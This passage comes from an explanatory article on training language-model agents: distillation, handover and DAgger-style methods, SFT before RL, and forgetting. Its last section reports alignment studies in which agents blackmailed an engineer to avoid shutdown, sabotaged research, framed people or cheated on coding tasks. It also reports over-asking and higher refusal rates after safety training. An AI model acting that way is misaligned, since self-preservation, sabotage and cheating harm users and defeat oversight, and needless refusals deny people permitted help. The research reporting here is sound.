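| Handover runs without masking the learner's turns | 31.8% |

The third row scores higher than the second with about a third fewer trajectories. But the benchmark has 500 tasks, so the difference between 36.0% and 40.0% is only 20 tasks, and some of it could be luck. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Another team's model, trained on about 5,000 plain demonstrations, scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but that team had reported 40.2%.

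Masking the learner's turns made a larger difference. Training the learner to copy those turns cancelled almost all the benefit of copying the teacher's, even though every run had succeeded. But the smaller learner, with 7 billion parameters, scored the same with and without masking. The repetition filter removed fewer than 4% of the larger learner's runs, yet leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. Without the filter, the smaller learner's score on a different set of tasks fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training.

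Lauffer and colleagues also report that later handovers helped more, but the difference was small. Models trained on early, middle and late handovers solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of tasks, and the best model solved only eight more tasks than the worst, so developers have little reason yet to prefer handing over at a particular turn.

DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this method. Once the teacher takes over, its actions determine the later states. The recorded openings also resemble the learner's behaviour less and less as training changes the learner. Repeating the process with the new learner would address the second problem.

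### Sharing the turns

Li and colleagues stayed closer to DAgger. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the learner or the teacher acted, and the teacher labelled every state either way. The teacher's share of turns fell over the course of training. When the teacher takes half of the turns, the learner acts five times in a row only 3% of the time, so it has little chance to drift far. That figure rises to 59% when the teacher takes a tenth of the turns.

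They trained two Qwen3 models, with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as the teacher, and tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on their system:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
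| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The RL row is not a fair comparison, because the RL models trained on 293 tasks and the others on 2,338. Of the rest, DAgger-style mixing did best at both model sizes. With the larger model, it led on-policy distillation by about 17 tasks and SFT by about 30.

A separate measurement supports the explanation that DAgger-style mixing reduces distribution shift. Li and colleagues let the smaller learner work alone and calculated the KL divergence from learner to teacher in the states it reached. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, so further training on the teacher's runs made the learner less like the teacher in the states the learner reached by itself. With DAgger-style mixing, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

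Labelling a 30-turn run takes 30 actions from the teacher, the same number as recording a 30-turn demonstration. The extra work is running the learner and collecting new runs as it changes. The teacher needs to supply only text, so a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities can serve as the teacher if its terms of use allow it.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains on states the learner reached, but the teacher scores what the learner wrote instead of writing an answer of its own. The learner completes a run by itself. The teacher then reads the run and calculates, at each token, the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Training lowers

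L = (1/N) · Σ KL(learner ‖ teacher), summed over the N tokens the learner wrote

Each term is the reverse KL divergence at one position, excluding positions in the environment's text. The teacher scores text without generating any, so its part is quick. In the largest runs in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), the teacher's scoring took at most 2.6% of each update's time, while generating the learner's attempts took 86.5% to 96.0%.

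This form of the loss requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher and learner must divide text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared.

On long tasks, on-policy distillation can start badly because a weak learner soon gets lost, and the teacher then has to score one unproductive turn after another. After about 3,000 training examples, Li and colleagues' smaller model solved 13 of 100 coding tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with DAgger-style mixing, in which the teacher took some of the turns and kept early runs on track. A short period of SFT beforehand can also give the learner a workable start.

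The loss can be very small when an agent is stuck in a loop and most needs correction. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence between learner and teacher turn by turn on ALFWorld, the simulated household. Late in the task, successful runs usually showed more divergence than failed ones, the opposite of what they expected. Their explanation is that a failing agent often repeats itself, and when a text is full of repetition, both models predict more of the same. If repetition fixes 90% of the probability for both models, they can disagree only about the remaining 10%, so a divergence that would have been 0.37 shrinks to at most 0.037.

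### Which turns to supervise

The early turns receive most of the training signal even in runs that go well. On ALFWorld, Zhou and colleagues found that the first turn alone made up about a quarter of the loss, and the last third of the turns about 4%. They used short test runs to set the length of the learner's attempts, so that training didn't spend time on late turns that few attempts reached. They also gradually shifted the loss from weighting every token equally to weighting every turn equally. With a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, these changes raised accuracy after 100 updates from 83.0% to 86.3% and cut training time from 4.4 hours to 1.9. Most of the time saving came from the shorter attempts.

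Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Is Not Enough*, asked whether the turn where learner and teacher disagree most is the one most worth correcting. They returned the learner to an earlier turn and let it continue for three turns, once by itself and once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher. The hint brought no improvement in 37% of 286 such tests. It helped most at the turn with the most disagreement in only a third of the runs. "Improvement" here means that the teacher gave the learner's continuation a higher probability, not that the learner solved the task.

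Their method applies this test during training. It picks the turn with the largest divergence, tries a hint, and, if the hint helps, trains the learner to act the same way without it. It also lengthens the learner's attempts as the learner improves. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner reached 47.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 36.4% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.3% for its 32-billion-parameter teacher. On WebShop, the shopping task, the method raised success from 9.6% to 14.4%, but a competing method reached 18.2%. The best way to choose turns seems to vary with the task.

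### What happens when SFT is tuned properly

Most of these comparisons use SFT or ordinary on-policy distillation as a baseline, and a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look better. Xie and colleagues went back to four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had clearly beaten SFT. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately and trained SFT only on demonstrations that had led to a correct result. These are the average scores:

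| Task | SFT, published | Distillation, published | SFT, re-run | Distillation, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining maths, coding and instruction-following experts | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| School maths | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| ALFWorld | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Harder maths with a Python tool | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

Distillation still scored higher in all four cases, but by 0.1 to 2.8 points instead of 5.5 to 34.3. In three of those cases, Xie and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests they report results on, which inflates both methods' scores.

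The ALFWorld gap had mostly disappeared before any tuning, when their first SFT run scored 65.7%. One likely reason is that they counted every action towards the loss, instead of only the agent's last message, which was the training software's default. Distillation improved too, from 63.1% to 78.0%, with a learning rate 20 times higher than the published one. Sun and colleagues trained all their methods at the published rate, so a higher learning rate might also have produced part of their improvement on ALFWorld.

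Xie and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of their own. They took a base model, used RL to turn copies of it into specialists, and trained another copy to combine the specialists' skills. One set of specialists covered maths, following instructions and database queries. The other covered household tasks, shopping and database queries, all of which take many turns. They measured the share of the specialists' improvement that the learner recovered. For example, if the base model scores 40%, the specialist 80% and the learner 78%, the learner has recovered 95%. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

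| | Mixed skills, SFT | Mixed skills, distillation | Agent tasks, SFT | Agent tasks, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement recovered | 98.2% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Change on unrelated tests, in points | −3.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| GPU-hours of training | 26 | 383 | 18 | 416 |

Three smaller models showed the same pattern, with no consistent winner on the specialists' tasks. Distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as SFT on the mixed skills and 23.1 times as many on the agent tasks. Those ratios leave out the 14 and 45 GPU-hours spent generating the demonstrations. Adding those hours to a single SFT run lowers the ratios to about 10 and 7. But developers can reuse demonstrations, while distillation needs new attempts in every run. Trying five learning rates on the agent tasks would take about 135 GPU-hours with SFT, including the demonstrations, and about 2,080 with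 distillation.

The learning rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. When only successful demonstrations were kept, SFT recovered about seven points more of the improvement. This filtering made little difference to distillation, which used only the demonstrations' prompts.

The small gap fits the theory of how errors compound. A copy of the base model can represent any of its specialists, so SFT's errors need not grow quadratically. Xie and colleagues prove that the success rates of teacher and learner differ by at most √(L/2), where L is the KL divergence from teacher to learner added up over a whole run. If L is 0.02, the difference is at most ten percentage points, however many turns the run has. This is a strict requirement in practice, because a run of 2,000 tokens would need an average divergence of only 0.00001 per token.

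The result changes when the teachers differ more from the learner. When a 1.7-billion-parameter learner copied 8-billion-parameter specialists on the agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of the specialists' improvement and distillation only 73.3%. But SFT also lowered the learner's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for distillation.

### When the extra cost is likely to pay

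According to Xie and colleagues, some recent large models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, use on-policy distillation to combine several teachers, while others, including Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, use SFT on the teachers' trajectories. The models in the controlled comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so it can't show that on-policy distillation wastes computing power in the large models that use it.

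For most teams, SFT on filtered demonstrations is the right first step, with its learning rate tuned separately. If this brings the learner close to the teacher, more expensive methods can add little. If a large gap remains, the test for compounding errors described earlier can guide the next step. Teacher labels for the states the learner reaches are most likely to help if the learner disagrees with the teacher much more often in its own runs than in the teacher's. Frequent disagreement in both kinds of run suggests a different problem, such as poor demonstrations or a learner that is too small.

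Long coding tasks are the most promising case, because a mistake in one turn can affect dozens of later turns. The methods of Lauffer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues also both improved on SFT in these tasks. Xie and colleagues didn't test either method or any repository-level coding, so it is unclear how much of the improvement better-tuned SFT would match. Handover runs are the easier of the two methods to try, since a single round can help and ordinary SFT software can train on the result.

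On-policy distillation makes more sense when the teacher's probabilities are available, attempts take little compute to run, and the learner must keep its other skills. The last condition often matters most for a general-purpose model. A team that needs an agent for one narrow job may not mind lower scores on unrelated tests, and it can often limit the drop by mixing older training examples into SFT.

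## Adding reward-based training after the examples

Copying a teacher more closely stops helping once the learner is about as good as the teacher. To improve further, the learner usually has to try its own solutions and find out which ones work, so many developers follow SFT with RL. In Lambert's outline of current practice, developers also train the model on human preferences to adjust its style, and use RL to improve its performance on tasks whose results software can check.

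*SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search company Valyu AI trained a small model this way. The model reads a query and chooses which specialised search agents should handle it. For SFT, stronger language models labelled each query with suitable agents based on its topic. These labels couldn't show which agent would find good results. In the RL stage, the chosen agent ran the search, and the reward depended on both the choice and the results. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT version. The finished model scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality that goes up to 1, compared with 0.552 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The team prompted Haiku without training it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

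### Why the examples come first

As described earlier, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of g attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pᵍ − (1 − p)ᵍ. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with both outcomes | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
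| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 8.3% | 50% | 16 |
| 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |

A learner that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can learn from only 0.8% of its groups of attempts, while one that succeeds once in five can learn from 83%.

SFT can close this gap quickly because success on a long task depends on getting many decisions right. In the earlier example, a learner that got each of ten decisions right half the time succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. If demonstrations raise its accuracy to 85% per decision, it succeeds about once in five attempts.

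Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much initial success RL needs. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but they never solved a test problem that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each of the 150 problems. RL left two of the models at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 47.6%. Before RL, Gemma-3-1B had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to start improving it.

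SFT on just 100 worked combinations helped the other two models. They then succeeded in 4.6% and 6.4% of attempts, and RL raised this to 31% and 45%. In a harder version, the models practised only one operation separately and saw the other only inside 300 worked combinations. They succeeded in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts before RL and 17% to 40% after it. The early successes were concentrated in a few problems. Gemma's came from only three of the 150 test problems, which it solved about one time in 20.

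### Fine-tuning on the learner's own successes

In a method between SFT on a teacher's work and full RL, developers collect the learner's own successes by rejection sampling, apply SFT to them, and repeat with the resulting learner.

This is closely related to RL with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A basic policy gradient raises the average of R · log π over the learner's attempts. Failures have R = 0, so only the ordinary log loss on the successes remains. In the yamllint example, SFT on the fixes that worked gave an average update of (−0.6, +0.45, +0.15). Since 40% of attempts succeed, averaging over all attempts multiplies that update by 0.4, which gives the policy gradient of (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06).

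The match is exact only while the attempts come from the current version of the learner. If developers collect 10,000 attempts and then make hundreds of updates, most of those updates use attempts from an older version. GRPO also gives failed attempts a negative weight, while this method ignores them.

Fine-tuning on successes is easier to run than RL, because developers can generate all the attempts in advance and use ordinary SFT software. But easy tasks supply too many of the training examples. If the learner attempts each task eight times, a task it solves seven times supplies seven times as many examples as a task it solves once. Keeping only one or two successes per task corrects this imbalance.

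### How much SFT is enough

Several experiments suggest stopping SFT before the score stops rising, even though RL needs some successes to start from.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through 5,000 programming problems, then gave every version the same RL training. In the table, *pass@10* is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and *entropy* measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

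| | 1 pass of SFT | 5.8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeed, before RL | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| Entropy before RL | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Best pass@10 during RL | 80.6% | 48.1% |

The version that scored better before RL did much worse during it. Its outputs varied so little that its eight attempts at a problem were often nearly identical. In one run, its success rate fell to 2% after 200 updates. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, so RL had very few successes to reinforce.

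The size of the effect is uncertain. All the scores come from 40 problems, and the gap in pass@10 after RL was much smaller, 59.7% versus 55.3%, when measured with 128 attempts per problem. Both scores were lower than before RL. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not show the reversal. It also lost entropy during SFT, but it succeeded in 35% to 41% of attempts, far above the 8.3% at which half the groups become useless. Low variety therefore seems most dangerous when the success rate is also low.

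Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a similar pattern in maths across hundreds of models. Eight passes through the same data gave a better SFT score than two but a worse result after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly and led to a worse final result than training on a random selection. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes improved transfer, but SFT was their last stage, so the two results don't conflict.

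Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. For Llama3-8B, the SFT score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the score after RL, compared with 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.94 for the loss on held-out solutions. To see why pass@64 helps, suppose two models both succeed in 20% of attempts. One has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the other always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. The first model gets useful comparisons from 83% of its groups and has a pass@64 score of almost 100%. The second gets no useful comparisons and scores 20%. The section on testing described agents that kept improving while their held-out loss rose. Such an agent may work well as it is but be a poor starting point for RL.

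There is less evidence on agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared moderate and excessive SFT before RL on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools. On the retail tasks, the agent with moderate SFT scored 78.3% after RL, and the agent with excessive SFT scored 70.3%. They write that excessive SFT also did worse on the airline tasks, but in their figures it did better, scoring 19.9% compared with 16.1% for moderate SFT.

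In maths, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 2 or 32 passes over the examples. The longer training raised its average score on five tests from 10.8% to 11.8% before RL, but lowered it from 20.0% to 17.5% after RL. They repaired most of the damage by averaging the overtrained model's weights with the original model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. The repair lowered the model's overall score before RL from 10.0% to 5.4%, so a team choosing a model by its SFT score would have rejected the repaired version, but it raised the score after RL from 14.9% to 17.5%.

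Too little SFT can also hurt performance after RL. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), this performance jumped once SFT had run for about 2,000 updates and peaked at around 3,000. The model remained easy to train with RL even when it fitted the demonstrations very closely.

The choice of demonstrations also affects the results of later RL. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) chose correct solutions that used different sequences of reasoning steps. Before RL, this slightly lowered the model's average accuracy, but the model had a mix of successes and failures on more problems. After RL, pass@8 across ten maths tests was up to 6.2 points higher.

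A sensible procedure is to save a copy of the model after each pass of SFT, then have every copy attempt a sample of the planned RL tasks at least eight times each, at the temperature RL will use. The best candidate is usually the copy that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others for the most tasks. A short trial of RL can reveal a collapse like the one Aphale and Liu saw, but Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

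### Mixing the two stages

Some methods use demonstrations and rewards together instead of switching from one to the other. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which the learner is given the first part of a demonstration and continues from there. It uses SFT on the demonstrated part and RL on the rest. Another method switches to SFT whenever the learner does badly. Both help the learner with tasks it could not solve alone.

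Running SFT and RL as separate stages is still hard to improve on. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on maths tests, compared with 53.2% for the best method that mixed the two. Correctly run SFT alone scored 52.2%, higher than three of the mixed methods. Earlier papers had reported gains from mixing because software bugs or poor settings had weakened the SFT used for comparison. On tests outside maths, one mixed method scored 62.5%, compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by RL.

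### Forgetting

Researchers call the loss of older skills during further training *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much SFT and RL forget when both learn a new task equally well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation, making dozens of versions with different settings. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in maths. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

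Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting without testing the old skills at all. Their measure is the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over inputs from the *new* task. In the yamllint example, the original probabilities for reread, join and branch are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose two trained versions both choose a working fix 95% of the time:

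| | Reread | Join | Branch | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old preference between the fixes | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Copies a teacher who always adds the branch | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.29 |

Both versions do the task equally well, but going by the measure, the second should forget more. RL tends to produce the first kind.

In the toy experiment with handwritten digits, where the old task was recognising clothes, a curve based on this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, a curve based on this measure explained 71%.

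If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, choosing labels close to the original model's answers should reduce forgetting in SFT. In the toy setting, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labels that stayed closest to those answers, and models trained on them with SFT forgot less than models trained with RL. Nobody can calculate such labels directly for a language model, so this part of the result only demonstrates the principle.

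*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), by Lai and colleagues, also found that RL forgets less. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, it credits RL's use of wrong answers as negative examples. They tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current learner | RL with a reward of 1 or 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
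| Answers from another model | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The difference came from whose answers the learner trained on, not from adding wrong answers. This is good evidence against the rival explanation, but it covers one task, and SimPO's loss differs from GRPO's in other ways.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, so that penalty doesn't explain RL's advantage either. SFT on correct answers that the original model had written itself still caused more forgetting than RL, but generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced the forgetting substantially. One likely reason is that a fixed set contains only a few of the model's possible answers to each question,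 and repeated training makes the model too sure of those few. For a team that fine-tunes on its model's own correct answers, generating new ones every pass is an easy precaution.

Chen and colleagues' result seems surprising because reverse KL, which RL resembles, is the divergence that lets a learner drop parts of what it is copying. They explain the result with a simplified model in which a bell curve represents a skill. If the learner has only one curve, it has to move that curve from the old skill to the new one, and reverse KL loses slightly more of the old skill than forward KL does (0.70 of the overlap, against 0.64). If the learner has a separate curve for each skill, reverse KL moves the new curve and leaves the old one almost untouched, while forward KL takes probability from the old one and loses 0.12 of the overlap. A large language model has many skills, so it is probably more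 like the second case.

KL divergence may not predict forgetting in general. In a later test, reported in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old skill than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence. It also preserved more of the internal components that the old skill depended on. The advice to train on the learner's own answers therefore has better support than the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting.

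SFT on another model's outputs doesn't always cause severe forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B after SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma forgot much more, which the paper attributes to a poorer match with the teacher. The Qwen model even outscored the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. When several teachers are equally good, it makes sense to choose the one whose answers the learner was already most likely to produce.

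### A robot arm that learned from its own attempts

In Shenfeld and colleagues' robot experiment, a policy also improved through reward after learning from demonstrations. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on recorded robot movements, practised picking up a can in simulation. In each round it made five attempts from each of 100 starting positions and received a reward only when it succeeded. It got better at the task while largely keeping its ability to open and close drawers. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy by SFT on about 1,000 successful runs from a different robot model. That copy also learned to pick up the can but lost more of its skill with drawers.

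The 500 attempts in each round took little time or effort because they ran in simulation. On a real arm, at 30 seconds each, one round would take more than four hours, and someone would have to put the can back after each attempt. Starting from good demonstrations is even more valuable for a physical robot than for a coding agent, because every attempt that is certain to fail uses up time on the machine.

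## Teaching values and conduct by demonstration

Developers also use demonstrations to teach conduct, such as refusing to deceive someone even when a lie would help finish the job. No collection of examples can cover every situation in which an agent could do harm, so the results depend heavily on how the model generalizes from them.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language-model agents faced fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an agent reads a company's e-mails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time.

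*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, compared several kinds of demonstration for preventing this. It measured misconduct as the average rate over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

They first had Claude write scenarios similar to the tests, sampled the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well. SFT on these had little effect. One likely reason is that the model already behaved well in most trials, so minimizing the log loss on its own good responses changed it little.

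For the second set, they added instructions while generating the responses, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the choice, while the earlier ones often just did the task.

In the third set, called "difficult advice", a user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why the grid's operators and managers should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. The model takes no action itself, so these examples are much less like the test.

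| Training examples | Amount of data | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar to the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar to the test, with reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar to the test, with reasons, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the difficult advice worked as well as training on the largest set, though it used one twenty-eighth as much data. It also gave the best results on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios similar to the test made the model safer on the test but did not improve its results on the wider assessment, so it did not make the model much safer elsewhere.

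Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The results fit that view, but the added instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. As the last step in preparing the difficult advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, even though the model that wrote the original answers had instructions to follow the constitution. The quality of the answers may therefore matter as much as whether they give reasons.

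### Documents, stories and later RL

Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when an agent faces a situation its safety training didn't cover, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

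To change those expectations, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat examples. With a large training set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

They also tested whether such gains survive RL. They trained one version of a smaller model only on general chat and agent examples, and three others on the constitution documents first. Two of those three then trained on examples of good conduct instead of the general ones. All four went through the same RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, and Anthropic reports that the versions that behaved better beforehand continued to do so throughout. This is encouraging, but the RL encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model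 from learning to cheat in RL tasks that reward cheating.

Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the original blackmail test. But Anthropic (2026) still documented misconduct by agents that summer, in new simulations that covered its own frontier models and those of five other companies.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Chat demonstrations in the style of the difficult advice improved all four safety tests, including two with tools. Synthetic documents improved most of the tests, but the team spent many weeks getting the documents to work. Early versions badly damaged the model's abilities, and the first models trained on the documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

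The demonstrations also caused a problem. To teach the model when to act and when to check with the user, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Examples in which the model answered clear requests directly would have shown it when not to ask.

### The same demonstrations, two different values

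Even a good set of demonstrations can be consistent with several values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wanted a model to prefer affordable things, but their examples only expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model that favours American products would make the same choices.

They wrote two *model specs*, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to a liking for American things. They generated a varied set of documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese demonstrations.

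The first model then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese demonstrations, so the demonstrations strengthened whichever value the documents supplied.

Log loss cannot show which value is right, because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated choice. Suppose the affordability rule and the American rule each give every demonstrated choice a probability of 0.9. Their losses are equal after one example and after 10,000. If the documents initially made the American rule ten times as plausible as the affordability rule, and the model updated the odds by the laws of probability, the odds would still be ten to one after all the examples.

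An example changes the odds when the two rules predict different choices, as when someone chooses a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. If the affordability rule gives that choice a probability of 0.9 and the American rule gives it 0.1, each such example multiplies the odds in favour of affordability by nine. Two examples would turn odds of ten to one against affordability into about eight to one in favour. Developers who can name the values they want to tell apart should therefore include cases where those values conflict. Documents are more useful for conflicts nobody has anticipated.

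Li, Wichers and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct by agents. Their spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement. They trained the model on demonstrations that were single-turn conversations, but tested it by putting it in charge of a company's e-mail.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
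| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the result in the last row. Under *Model spec midtraining*, the developers explain that these models, unlike the ones in the cheese experiment, had already been through instruction training, so the documents can help even after it.

The advantage shrinks with more demonstrations. When trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents. At that point, the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

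They also compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer specs, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that divided them into more detailed rules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes twisted a rule to justify causing harm. The rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 12% with the detailed rules and to 2% with the explanations.

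### OpenAI's midtraining result

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding more documents about well-behaved AIs lowered a measure of misconduct from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the good action, and another copy on as many documents about AIs that choose the bad one. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three with SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

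On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document makes misconduct a more prominent subject for the model, which helps it learn good conduct during RL.

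This does not contradict the cheese experiment. The documents are supposed to help a model interpret demonstrations of good conduct, and OpenAI's models never trained on any. The result is harder to reconcile with the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, where the only demonstrations were ordinary chat examples. The content of the documents may explain the difference. Anthropic's documents discussed one character and the reasons for its behaviour, while OpenAI's mostly retold scenarios in which some AI picks an action. The later training also differed. Nobody has yet tested both sets of documents on the same model.

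### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used rewards to teach conduct. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated difficult conversations in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the model's answer. These conversations made up 5% of an RL run, and the researchers trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing power on standard tasks only.

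The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. In another run, the 5% came only from health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

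Another control used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. So practising on difficult conversations was not enough to produce the gains, which came from what the reward favoured.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

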